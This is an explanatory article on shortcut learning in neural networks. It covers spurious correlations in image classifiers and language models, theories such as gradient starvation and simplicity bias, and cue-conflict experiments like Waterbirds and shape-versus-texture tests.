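# Shortcut learning: why neural networks follow surface patterns instead of context

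## What a shortcut is and what it means to respond to context

Shortcut learning is the tendency of neural networks to learn rules that work on data like their training data but fail elsewhere, because the rules depend on a cue that usually accompanies the right answer but does not make it right. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Training runs examples through the network and adjusts the weights to reduce its errors, regardless of how it reaches its answers. If most photographs of cows in the training data also show grass, a rule that detects grass will do nearly as well in training as a rule that detects cows.

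Researchers also write about shortcut learning as "Clever Hans behaviour", spurious correlations, confounders or dataset bias, and mostly mean the same thing. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, traces the name "Clever Hans" to a horse that seemed to understand human language but took its cues from its questioners' faces.

The cow example comes from three photographs in *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018), printed beside the labels that a commercial image tagger gave them. For a cow in an alpine pasture, the tagger returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99, along with "pasture" and "grass". For a cow on a beach, its top five labels included water, beach and seashore, but not cow. For a third picture, also by the sea, the closest label was "mammal". These photographs only illustrate the problem, but the paper also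 measured it, using images from camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by passing animals. A classifier trained at ten locations mislabelled 19% of new images from those locations and 41% of images from nine other locations. Cropping each image to a box around the animal reduced the error rates to 8% and 20%. The error still more than doubled at new locations, so scenery is probably not the whole explanation, since lighting and camera type also change with the location. The benchmark is still in use. *WildIng* (2026), which presents a newer method for wildlife images, reports accuracy on the same familiar and unfamiliar locations.

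With language models, the misleading cue can be the grammatical pattern of a request. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) asked a model "Where is Paris located?" and it answered "France". It gave the same answer to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which is meaningless but has the same sequence of parts of speech.

The model might answer this way simply because it associates Paris with France. To get around this problem, Shaib and colleagues further trained OLMo-2, a family of openly released models, on about 21,600 examples in which each subject area had its own sentence pattern. The largest model then completed 94% of the facts correctly when they came in their usual pattern, but only 40% when they came in the pattern of another subject area. Replacing key words with their antonyms left accuracy at 93%, even though it changed the meaning. Replacing them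 with random words cut accuracy to 13%, so the nonsense question about Paris is a more extreme case than the controlled experiment supports. The experiment does support the claim that the sentence pattern can outweigh the meaning as long as the sentence reads fluently.

Their evidence on models as released is weaker. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 69% on a sentiment task when a reworded prompt followed a familiar pattern and 36% when it followed an unfamiliar one. But Shaib and colleagues did not know whether GPT-4o had trained on the data in question, and they call the result speculative. They also counted a pattern as familiar if the model had already answered correctly with it, so this sorting alone produces some of the gap. They did not test reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering.

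### Four kinds of decision rule

A decision rule is any mapping from inputs to answers, good or bad. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) sorts such rules into four sets, each contained in the one before it. Its example is a small collection of images, each showing a white star or a white moon. In the training images, the stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right.

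1. All possible rules. "Answer 'star' if the image contains a white pixel" is one of them, and it fails even on the training images, since moons are white too.
2. Rules that get the training images right. Some of these amount to memorising the pictures and fail on fresh ones, which is the familiar problem of overfitting.
3. Rules that also get fresh images right, provided the fresh images come from the same source. At least three rules qualify here: go by the shape, count the white pixels (the moons are smaller), or go by the position.
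4. The intended rule, which is to go by the shape. It keeps working when the stars and moons move around or change size.

A shortcut is a rule that works on new images from the same source as the training data but is not the intended rule. When Geirhos and colleagues trained a simple three-layer network on images of stars and moons, it learned to classify the shapes by their position. When they moved the shapes, its accuracy fell to the level of random guessing. They add that a convolutional network, which scans the whole image with the same small filters, could not have learned this shortcut. Which shortcut a network learns therefore depends on its design as well as on the data.

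The ordinary test missed the shortcut because datasets are usually split at random into a training part and a test part, so both come from the same source, P. This is called an in-distribution test. A rule's accuracy on it is the probability that the rule answers correctly on an example drawn from P. If the position rule and the shape rule give the same answer on every image that P can produce, they have the same accuracy, and a larger test set only estimates that accuracy more precisely. Telling the rules apart requires images on which they disagree, which P cannot produce. A test built from such images is called an out-of-distribution test.

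Passing one out-of-distribution test does not show that a network has avoided shortcuts. Randomising the sizes of the stars and moons exposes a network that counts pixels, but a network that relies on position can still pass. A pass is evidence about the cue that the test varied, but not much evidence about other cues. Failing a test also does not mean that the network cannot generalise. Geirhos and colleagues point to networks that label abstract striped patterns "guitar" with high confidence. These networks generalise far beyond their training photographs, but not in the intended way.

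### Features, shifts and groups

A core feature is a property that the task should depend on, such as the shape of the animal. A spurious feature, such as the grass, occurs with the right answer in the training data but is not what the task is about. The link between a spurious feature and the answer is called a spurious correlation.

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* distinguishes correlations that exist in the world from those that arise when people collect the data. Waterbirds, for example, spend more time near water than landbirds do. But if every waterbird picture in a collection carries a photographer's signature and no landbird picture does, the signature predicts the label only in that collection. Gathering pictures from more photographers would break the link with the signature, but the link with water would remain even in a representative sample.

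Shortcuts cause problems under distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of large general-purpose models, sorts shifts into three main kinds. Below, x is the input and y is the correct label.

- In covariate shift the inputs p(x) change while the correct label for a given input, p(y|x), stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model that trained on daytime images and then has to work at night.
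- In label shift the frequencies of the labels p(y) change while the look of each class, p(x|y), does not. A new camera site with more coyotes and fewer bobcats would be a case.
- In concept shift p(y|x) itself changes, so that the same input now deserves a different label, as when an office redefines which messages count as urgent.

A cow on a beach is still a cow, so moving from pastures to beaches is covariate shift for the full image. For a network that responds only to the background, the same move looks like concept shift, because sand used to mean "no cow" and now often means "cow". The relationship between image and label seems to change only because the network ignores the animal, which still predicts the label.

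How badly a shortcut hurts depends on how often the spurious feature and the label come apart, and an average can hide this. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset to make it visible. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, so that 95% of the waterbirds in the training set appeared on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. Label and background together define four groups. Suppose there are 1,000 such birds, half of each kind, and a classifier that reads only the background:

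| Group | Birds | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 475 | 475 |
| Waterbird on land | 25 | 0 |
| Landbird on land | 475 | 475 |
| Landbird on water | 25 | 0 |

The classifier scores 95% on average and 0% on the mismatched birds, without using any features of the birds themselves. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the lowest-scoring group, which here is 0%. On a test set with equal numbers in all four groups, the same classifier would score 50%, which is chance.

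Real networks fall somewhere between the background-only rule and the intended rule. Sagawa and colleagues measured 97.3% average accuracy and 60.0% accuracy in the worst group with standard training, which picks weights to minimise the average error on the training data. When they stopped training early, the figures were 93.8% and 6.7%, very close to those of the background-only rule. A low worst-group score alone does not prove that a network uses a shortcut, since a rare group can also be hard to learn because it has few examples (the training set had only 56 waterbirds on land). Here, the close match with the background-only rule makes a shortcut the more likely explanation.

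Worst-group accuracy is also limited because someone must name the spurious feature before anyone can form the groups, and some examples must break the correlation between that feature and the label. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, define a spurious attribute as one that occurs with more than one label, as water does with both kinds of bird. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* objects that a perfect correlation can be spurious too. The stars and moons example supports this objection. No training image shows a star in a moon's position, so there is no mismatched group to measure, but the network still took the shortcut.

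### What a language model has to go on

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. In pretraining, developers have the network predict the next token over an enormous body of text (3 trillion tokens for OLMo-2) and adjust its weights when it predicts badly. This makes the model good at continuing text, which is different from following instructions, so developers add instruction tuning, further training on pairs of instructions and good responses. They often produce these pairs in bulk. Shaib and colleagues describe one such collection, FlanV2, which fits its examples into a fixed set of templates. A particular phrasing can then appear with a particular task, much as grass appears with cows.

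After training, the model has two sources for an answer. Parametric knowledge is what it has stored in its weights, for instance that Paris is in France. Context is the text it receives with a request, including documents and earlier turns of the conversation. The two usually agree, but they can conflict. Suppose a user pastes in a letter from a cousin who lives in Paris, Texas, and asks which country the cousin lives in. The correct answer is the United States, but the model's parametric knowledge favours France. Context reliance is how often a model answers from the context when the two sources conflict.

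A language model that answers "France" gives too little weight to the surrounding text, whereas the image classifier in the cow problem gives too much weight to what surrounds the object. Both follow a cue that is easy to use and usually right. Trained networks tend to use simple features even when more complex ones predict better (simplicity bias), and a strong association between two names is about as simple as a green background.

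A model can make two kinds of error with context. It can ignore context that matters, as when a user mentions a nut allergy, asks for a dessert ten messages later, and gets a recipe for walnut cake. It can also be influenced by context that doesn't matter, as when a remark about the weather changes its answer to a sum. Using more context is therefore not a sensible goal on its own, because a model that responded to every word would never make the first error but would constantly make the second. A test for only one of these errors can reward a model for making the other.

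Image classifiers make the same two errors. Geirhos and colleagues describe a picture of a cat with the skin texture of an elephant, which standard networks label "elephant". The networks ignore the shape, which should determine the label, and follow the texture instead. In the fine-tuning experiment on OLMo-2, both errors appeared in response to the wording of the request. Substituting antonyms barely affected the answers, even though it changed the meaning. Rephrasing the request in a new sentence pattern with essentially the same meaning cut accuracy by more than half.

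### Whether "spurious" is a matter of opinion

All of this assumes that someone can say which features a model should rely on. In *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, Bell and Wang (2026) doubt that the data can determine this. In statistics, a spurious correlation is one that is not causal, but Bell and Wang found that only 12 of 287 machine-learning papers on the subject used the term in that sense. The rest called a correlation spurious because it fails to generalise (126 papers), is irrelevant to the task (104), causes harm (80) or is one a human would not use (53), with some papers giving more than one reason.

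These reasons can conflict. The correlation between tides and the brightness of the night is spurious in the statistical sense, because the moon drives both, but it is stable and good for prediction. Human vision is a poor standard for a medical system that is supposed to outperform doctors. Even generalisation, which looks like the firmest of the four criteria, depends on which datasets the researcher decides matter, because no rule generalises to every conceivable dataset. Bell and Wang also discuss a photograph from ImageNet, a standard image collection, of an angler holding up a tench. The official label is "tench", which makes the angler irrelevant, although the angler was presumably the main subject for whoever took the picture.

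Those who reply to this objection usually accept most of it. Geirhos and colleagues write that the intended solution is "clearly in the eye of the beholder". *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* defines a feature as spurious relative to a task, and the intended task determines which features are relevant. If the aim is to sort pictures by habitat, the background becomes the core feature and the bird becomes the spurious one. Once somebody has fixed the aim, an experiment can determine whether a network relies on the wrong feature.

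That reply seems right for a bird classifier, which has one task. It is harder to apply to a language model, whose task changes with each request. A stored fact is the misleading cue when the user says "Answer only from the attached report", but the model needs that fact when asked to "check the attached report for mistakes". When a user pastes in a report and asks a question without either instruction, reasonable people can disagree about whether answering from memory is a failure. Anyone who designs a test of context reliance has to decide that before counting errors.

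## Why training favours the easy cue: the theory

Training changes a network's weights in whatever direction reduces its errors fastest, and some features reduce errors faster than others. A model with only two weights is enough to show how this produces a shortcut, and that the shortcut should fade with enough training. In real networks the shortcut often persists, and most of the theory is about why.

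### A model with two weights

Suppose every example has a label y, which is +1 or −1, and a spurious attribute a, which is also +1 or −1 and agrees with the label with probability α. In a collection of bird pictures, y could be the kind of bird and a the background. The model's output is

w_c·β_c·y + w_s·β_s·a

and the sign of the output is its answer. Training adjusts the core weight w_c and the spurious weight w_s. The strengths β_c and β_s are fixed properties of the data. A background that fills most of the picture has a larger β than a small bird. The core feature always points to the right label, so a model that used it alone would make no errors.

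The loss is the squared error, ½(y − output)², averaged over all examples, and both weights start at zero. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to how quickly the loss falls as that weight increases. The output is zero at the start, so the error on each example is y. The core weight's initial rate of change is therefore proportional to the average of y·β_c·y, which is β_c. For the spurious weight, it is proportional to the average of y·β_s·a, which is β_s(2α − 1), because y·a equals +1 with probability α and −1 otherwise.

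Let β_c = 1, β_s = 2 and α = 0.95, with a step size of 0.1. After one step, the core weight is 0.10 and the spurious weight is 0.1 × 2 × 0.9 = 0.18. On a mismatched example, where a = −y, the output is (0.10 − 2 × 0.18)y = −0.26y, which has the opposite sign to the label y, so the prediction is wrong.

A feature's strength affects both the size of the update and the output, so after the first step the model misclassifies a mismatched example whenever β_s²(2α − 1) is larger than β_c². If the two features are equally strong, the core feature determines the prediction. But with α = 0.95, the spurious feature needs to be only about 5% stronger to determine it instead.

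Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, prove an equivalent condition for an idealised, infinitely wide network with a different loss. When the condition holds, the loss at first falls on matched examples and rises on mismatched ones. Their proof assumes that separate sets of weights handle the two features, and it doesn't establish how long this initial period lasts. They also recorded the outputs of ResNet-50, an ordinary image network, as it trained on Waterbirds, the dataset of birds pasted onto backgrounds. For landbirds on land, the response to the background alone settled much sooner than the response to the bird alone.

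### What happens if training continues

In the two-weight model, the average loss reaches zero only when w_c = 1 and w_s = 0. Any other spurious weight leaves some loss on the matched examples, the mismatched ones or both. Continuing training with the same step size gives the following results. The last two columns show the output multiplied by the label, so a negative number is a wrong answer.

| Steps | Core weight | Spurious weight | Matched example | Mismatched example |
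|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.46 | −0.26 |
| 4 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.88 | −0.45 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.95 | −0.36 |
| 30 | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.99 | 0.67 |
| 300 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

By step 10 the model fits the matched examples almost perfectly. Most of the remaining error comes from the mismatched 5%, and reducing it means replacing the spurious weight with the core weight. This takes far longer than learning the shortcut because so few examples drive the change. Still, the model classifies the mismatched examples correctly from step 30 onwards.

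This would explain why Sagawa and colleagues' Waterbirds network failed on almost all of the worst group when they stopped training early, but not why it still did poorly on that group after full training.

Either of two small changes makes the shortcut permanent even in this model. The first is to set α = 1, so that there are no mismatched examples to push the spurious weight back down. The weights then settle at 0.2 and 0.4, and a mismatched example seen later gets an output of −0.6. The second is to make the core feature imperfect. Suppose the network's reading of the bird agrees with the label 90% of the time, the background agrees 95% of the time, and the two err independently. The solution with the lowest squared error then gives the bird a share of 0.32 in the output and the background a share of 0.67. Because the background is the better predictor on the training data, even a perfect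 training procedure would find the shortcut.

The case in the table is harder to explain. The network still relies on the cue, even though the core feature is fully reliable and some examples break the correlation.

### Simplicity bias and gradient starvation

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measured how strongly networks prefer simple features. They built inputs from several blocks, each carrying its own information about the label. The fewer straight pieces a decision boundary needs to get the best possible accuracy from a block alone, the simpler the block. A linear block needs one piece, while a "5-slab" block needs several because its classes alternate across five bands.

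After training, they scrambled one kind of block at a time and measured the probability that the network ranked a random positive example above a random negative one. Scrambling the simplest block reduced this to 0.5, which is chance. Scrambling all the complex blocks left it at 1.0, so the networks had not used them. The result was the same for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, and increasing the number of complex blocks didn't change it.

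This is more extreme than anything in the two-weight model, which always gives both features some weight when the correlation is perfect. But the simple block was enough for a perfect score, so these experiments resemble the case α = 1. They show which feature a network uses when it doesn't need the others, but not whether it would keep using the simple feature if that feature were sometimes wrong. The definition of simplicity also depends on knowing the blocks in advance, and a photograph isn't divided into blocks. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that earlier work lacked a general definition of a feature. They give a rigorous treatment, but only for networks with one hidden layer.

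Gradient starvation is one proposed explanation for why training favours the easy cue. Classifiers usually minimise cross-entropy loss, which for two classes equals log(1 + e^(−m)), where the margin m is the output multiplied by the label (+1 or −1). An example's influence on the weights is proportional to 1/(1 + e^m), which is 0.5 at a margin of 0, 0.05 at a margin of 3, and 0.007 at a margin of 5. Once one feature has given an example a large margin, that example contributes almost nothing to learning a second feature.

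*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for a setting in which one feature appears in every example of a class and another in only some. The frequent feature slows the learning of the rarer one. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) showed something similar in *Gradient Starvation*, using points on a plane. When a straight line could not quite separate the two classes, a network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When they shifted the points slightly so that a straight line could separate the classes, the network used the horizontal coordinate and ignored the other. Longer training, a different optimiser and several standard forms of regularisation (methods for discouraging overfitting) did not restore the curved boundary.

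In that example, the easy coordinate classifies every training point correctly. If 5% of the points contradicted it, they would still have large gradients and keep pushing the network towards the second coordinate. Gradient starvation alone therefore explains shortcuts best when exceptions are absent or very rare. Research on instruction tuning applies a related argument, about how gradients shift between examples, to a model's declining use of context.

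### Margins, skews and availability

Exceptions lose their influence if the network can fit them some other way, most obviously by memorising them. When a linear model can classify its training data perfectly, gradient descent on cross-entropy keeps enlarging the weights, and their direction approaches that of the maximum-margin solution. This solution has the smallest weights that give every training example a margin of at least 1. In the two-weight model, it uses only the core feature, because any weight on the spurious feature reduces the margin of the mismatched examples.

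Suppose each mismatched example also has an incidental detail of its own, such as a particular pattern of twigs, with a strength of 4. (Sixteen unrelated details of strength 1 have the same combined effect.) The model can put a weight on this detail too. The matched examples also have such details, but far too many to be worth memorising one by one. With a single mismatched example in the training set, the maximum-margin solution has a core weight of 0.33 and a spurious weight of 0.33, and it memorises the exception, so it classifies every training example correctly. A new mismatched example, whose details were not in the training set, scores −0.33 and is misclassified. With five exceptions, the weights are 0.60 and 0.20, and the new example scores +0.20. The changeover comes at three exceptions. Each exception needs its own memorised weight, so with enough of them, relying more on the bird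 takes less total weight.

In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2020), Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur called this effect a geometric skew. They studied linear classifiers on tasks where the core features fully determine the label, to rule out the explanation that the shortcut predicts better. They also identified a statistical skew, which needs no memorisation. With cross-entropy loss, the influence of the spurious feature can fall as slowly as one over the logarithm of the number of steps, so halving it can require squaring the number of steps. In the table above, which uses squared loss, the spurious weight eventually falls by a steady 1.6% per step.

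A 2023 paper by Puli, Zhang and colleagues, *Don't Blame Dataset Shift!*, attributes shortcut learning to the preference for large margins itself. In their linear task, the core feature again determines the label, yet the maximum-margin solution can still depend more on the shortcut, even when the model has fewer weights than training examples and so cannot memorise freely. All of these results are for linear models. Deep networks trained on cross-entropy also tend to increase their margins, but it is much harder to say what counts as a small solution for them, so the calculation applies to them only by analogy.

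*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2024) replaces the idea of simplicity with two quantities, predictivity and availability. Predictivity is how reliably a feature indicates the label in training, and availability is how easily a network can extract the feature from the input. Lai and Jin review this work in *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) and report that the networks tended to favour available features over more predictive ones, and that deeper nonlinear networks did so more strongly. In the theory accompanying the experiments, this bias is absent from linear models but appears in networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged.

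That fits the two-weight model, where the strengths β_c and β_s affect the early steps but not the final solution, as long as exceptions exist. Availability is a useful name for β. Researchers can set it in an experiment by making a cue larger or brighter, but nobody knows its value beforehand in an ordinary photograph. Inferring it from the cues the network ended up using doesn't explain why the network used them.

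### A proof for a nonlinear network

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, analyse the training of a nonlinear network without simplifying the network or the training procedure. SGD is stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights on small random batches of examples. XOR, or "exclusive or", is the rule "exactly one of these two is true". In their data, each example is a list of d values, each +1 or −1, and the label is +1 when the first two values differ. Neither of these values alone is correlated with the label, so a network has to combine them. The third value is a cue that agrees with the label except in a small share λ of examples (1 − α in the earlier notation). The remaining values are noise. The network has two layers of weights, trained together on fresh examples at every step.

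Training goes through three stages:

- Very briefly, the neurons sort themselves out. Each one either already treats the cue in a way that helps, or its weight on the cue changes sign until it does.
- The weights on the cue then grow exponentially. The weights on the XOR combination grow at a similar percentage rate, but with a starting push smaller by a factor of about √d, because only the examples in which the noise nearly cancels push a neuron towards XOR. With 10,000 values per example, that is a factor of 100. By the end of this stage the cue alone decides the network's answers.
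- For the rest of training, the margins on the matched examples are large. Their influence shrinks exponentially with the margin, and the XOR weights hardly grow at all.

By the theorem, as d grows, accuracy approaches 100% on matched examples and 0% on mismatched ones, after roughly as much training as would be enough to learn XOR if the cue were absent. This amounts to a rigorous version of gradient starvation, but it requires the share of exceptions to shrink towards zero faster than 1/log d, so it does not cover a share fixed at 5%.

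For a fixed share of exceptions, LaBonte and Muthukumar offer simulations and a simplified calculation. The weights on the cue overshoot and then fall, which weakens the suppression. In simulations with 100 values per example and enough exceptions, several neurons learned XOR at around step 500. The network then consisted of separate groups of neurons for XOR and for the cue, and it never entirely lost the cue. Their calculation for a single neuron gives the growth rate of the XOR weight as 2λ(1 − λ)·log((1 − λ)/λ), where λ is the share of exceptions. The rate is 0.40 when 10% of examples are exceptions and 0.09 when 1% are, so recovery is more than four times slower at 1%.

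This matches the pattern in the table: the network learns the cue quickly, and the exceptions then slowly correct its reliance on it. Because the network sees new examples at every step, it gains nothing by memorising exceptions, so the proof does not cover memorisation, which the margin account relies on. The proof is also limited to two-layer networks, inputs of ±1, and one cue competing with one core feature. LaBonte and Muthukumar themselves warn against treating guarantees for such simple settings as guarantees about real systems.

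### How the amount of data changes the preferred feature

In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) treat learning as data compression, without modelling the steps of training. To send someone the labels of N examples, one can describe a rule for predicting them and then add extra bits to correct its errors. The total message length is the length of the rule plus N times the extra bits per example. They hypothesise that a trained network behaves like the rule that gives the shortest message.

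An example with invented numbers illustrates this. Suppose a rule based on background takes 100 bits to describe and wastes 0.30 bits per example. A rule based on the animal takes 1,000 bits and wastes 0.05 bits per example. A third rule also identifies the camera from subtle traces in each picture and uses information about which animals that camera usually records. It takes 10,000 bits and wastes none.

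| Training examples | Background rule | Animal rule | Animal and camera rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | **400** | 1,050 | 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 3,100 | **1,500** | 10,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 300,100 | 51,000 | **10,000** |

As the dataset grows, the model first drops one shortcut, once there are enough examples to justify the longer description of the animal. With still more data, it learns a different shortcut, relying on the camera, which helps to predict labels in this collection. This second shortcut is complex, so a bias towards simple rules protects against it while data is limited. A model trained on a limited dataset can therefore be more robust than one trained on a huge dataset.

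Marty and colleagues tested this on an altered version of Colored MNIST, a set of coloured handwritten digits. The task was to say whether a digit was below or above 5. Colour was the simple cue, and the complex one was a small watermark in the last column of pixels, drawn from a bank of random patterns. They predicted the training-set size at which a network would switch from one feature to another, then trained networks on datasets of many sizes. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976 across versions of the task. When colour was less reliable, networks switched to the digit's shape with less training data, and when the bank of watermarks was larger, they needed more data to switch away from shape. The networks switched gradually, whereas the theory predicts a sudden jump.

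The agreement is impressive, but the prediction is less independent of the result than it looks. Nobody can compute the shortest description of a rule, so Marty and colleagues estimated it by training networks on each feature separately and measuring how much data they needed. They were therefore predicting which feature a network would choose from how fast similar networks learned each feature in isolation. This is still useful because it lets researchers measure availability before the features compete. However, the method requires a dataset in which researchers can scramble each feature separately, which they cannot do with a large photograph collection. The theory also treats the candidate rules as using entirely different features, which is not true of such a collection either.

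### When imbalance helps

Although exceptions to the cue help a network learn the core feature, Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, found that an imbalanced training set can work better than one in which the cue is right exactly half the time. They trained very small transformers, the type of network behind language models, on lists of five whole numbers from 0 to 19. The label was whether the sum was odd or even, and the cue was whether the largest number was odd or even. They ran each setting 30 times and counted a run as successful if, at some checkpoint, the network got all 2,048 test examples right in which the cue gave the wrong answer.

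| Network | Cue right in 50% of training examples | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, one attention head | 33% | 7% | 0% |
| Two layers, two attention heads | 0% | 43% | 77% |

Chou and Hoang attribute this to saturation of the shortcut. The network quickly learns a cue that is right 90% of the time, after which the examples that match the cue produce little gradient. The exceptions, which the network still gets wrong, then dominate the gradient. In the larger network, their gradient was about 17 times that of the matched examples by the end of training. A network with a second layer can learn the correct rule in response, while a network with one layer keeps relying on the cue. Chou and Hoang say this explanation is consistent with their measurements of the networks' internal workings, but they did not test it by intervening on the gradients.

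The 0% can be read more simply as a failure to learn difficult arithmetic than as a shortcut, because a cue that is right half the time carries no information about the label. Chou and Hoang found no strong shortcut circuit in those networks. With numbers only up to 10, the same two-layer network succeeded in all ten runs on balanced data. So imbalance probably helped these networks start learning a hard rule, and the result is weak evidence that balancing a dataset causes shortcuts. Chou and Hoang did not test any of the usual balancing methods.

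Depth also doesn't reliably help. In a version of the task that used remainders after division by three, a one-layer network reached 50%, while the best two-layer network reached 27%. Success was often temporary. Under a stronger penalty on large weights, 21 of 30 runs of the larger network reached a perfect score, but 15 of those 21 later came close to relying on the shortcut again.

### Where the accounts conflict

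Gradient starvation and saturation both rest on the fact that examples a network already gets right stop influencing it. Pezeshki and colleagues use this to explain why the second feature goes unlearned, while Chou and Hoang use it to explain why the network finally learns it. The results probably differ because of the exceptions, the examples where the easy cue and the core feature disagree. The points on the plane included none, while 90% agreement in a training set of 16,384 lists leaves about 1,600. According to the margin account, whether exceptions teach the core feature also depends on whether the network can memorise them more easily. Together these results suggest that shortcut learning is worst when a large network makes many passes over a fixed dataset with only a few exceptions, though nobody has proved this for a deep network.

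Networks can use a simple feature even when a complex one separates the classes by a wider margin. Lai and Jin describe an experiment by Shah and colleagues in which this happened. A preference for large margins alone would predict the opposite, unless we measure the margin inside the network, where the simple feature may well have the wider one.

Researchers also disagree about whether gradient descent is responsible. Most of the theory above explains the bias by the order in which gradients build up weights. Lai and Jin cite work by Teney and colleagues, who found that networks with random weights already tend to compute simple functions before any training. On this view, the bias comes from the architecture, particularly from units such as ReLU, and a different training procedure would not remove it. The two explanations are compatible, since gradient descent could add to a preference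 that the architecture already has, but the first implies changing the training procedure and the second implies changing the architecture.

*Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (Şirin, Hou and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence from larger networks and ordinary images. It covers tasks where fine texture matters more than shape, such as classifying tissue samples, textiles and types of ground. The researchers split each image into low-frequency components, which capture gradual changes such as shading, and high-frequency components, which capture fine detail. ResNet-50 relied mostly on a few low-frequency components. Removing these from both the training and the test images raised accuracy by up to 10% on in-distribution tests and up to 40% on images with added fog.

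The in-distribution gain is hard to reconcile with the idea that a shortcut is at least the best rule for the training distribution, and it fits an account based on availability better. It could also fit the compression account if the datasets, which ranged from 10,000 to 350,000 images, were too small to justify the more complex rule. Removing the low frequencies also changes the scale of the inputs, which can make training easier for reasons unrelated to shortcuts. Large pretrained models with one newly trained layer on top sometimes depended on low frequencies in the same way, although the largest could overcome this.

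## Experiments that plant or remove a cue

To test whether a network relies on a cue, an experimenter can change the cue, leave the core feature and the correct label alone, and compare the network's answers. Removing the low frequencies from an image and measuring the change in accuracy is one example. Comparing ordinary photographs doesn't isolate the effect of the background, because other things change along with it. If the experimenter pastes the same cow onto a pasture and a beach, only the background can explain a difference in the network's answers.

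Experimenters can plant the cue in the training data to see whether a network learns it, or change the cue in the test inputs of a trained network. They can also delete the core feature and see how much accuracy remains. Each conclusion depends on how clean the edit is. For example, cutting an animal out of an image leaves an unnatural edge that could confuse a network.

### Shape against texture

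The picture of a cat with elephant skin comes from an experiment by Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They started with 160 photographs of objects in 16 categories, such as cat, bottle and truck, and 48 pictures of textures, such as animal skin. They kept only pictures that all four of their ImageNet-trained networks classified correctly. Then they used style transfer, which repaints one image with the surface pattern of another, to make 1,280 images whose shape and texture belonged to different categories. The networks classified these images, and so did ten people, who saw each one only briefly.

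| | Chose the shape | Chose the texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

These shares leave out every answer that matched neither cue.

To find out whether the training data caused the preference, Geirhos and colleagues repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted images chose the shape 81% of the time. It also put the right label among its top five guesses for 82.6% of ordinary ImageNet photographs, while a network trained on ordinary photographs did so for 16.4% of the repainted ones. A network limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels reached 70.0% on ordinary ImageNet but 10.0% on the repainted version. Small patches are therefore enough to label most ImageNet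 photographs, so a network can do well in training without learning much about overall shape.

Later work has mostly criticised the conflict images. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, point out that many of the images are hard to recognise, such as one in which a keyboard disappears under elephant skin. When 88 people tried to name the cues, their agreement was 0.73 for shapes and 0.29 for textures, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The shape share also does not measure how well a network recognises either cue. A network that identifies 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same share as one that identifies 80% and 20%.

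The choice of permitted labels also affects the measured shape share. With ImageNet's full set of labels, the convolutional networks that Kim and colleagues tested identified 4% of the shapes and 21% of the textures on average, which implies a shape share of 16%. With a restricted set, the same networks identified 20% and 30% on the same images, which implies a share of 40%. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) adds that the texture pictures also contained colour and pieces of outline, and that people answered by clicking on icons, which may have made them more likely to choose by shape.

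The percentages in the table are therefore poor measures of preference. The evidence that using local detail helps on ImageNet is stronger, because the results for small patches and repainted training images don't depend on the conflict images.

### Birds on the wrong background

The Waterbirds dataset plants a background cue in its training data by pasting birds onto pictures of water or land. Sagawa and colleagues labelled seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, puffins and mallards, as waterbirds and all other species as landbirds. They used oceans and lakes as water backgrounds, and bamboo and broadleaf forests as land backgrounds. They cut out and pasted every bird the same way, so rough edges alone can't explain why networks do worse on birds with mismatched backgrounds.

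The training set has 4,795 images. The 56 waterbirds on land make up 5% of the waterbirds, which implies about 1,060 waterbirds on water, 180 landbirds on water and 3,490 landbirds on land. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, so the rare groups are large enough to measure. The 97.3% average accuracy for standard training is weighted to match the proportions in the training set, and a plain average over the test images would be lower.

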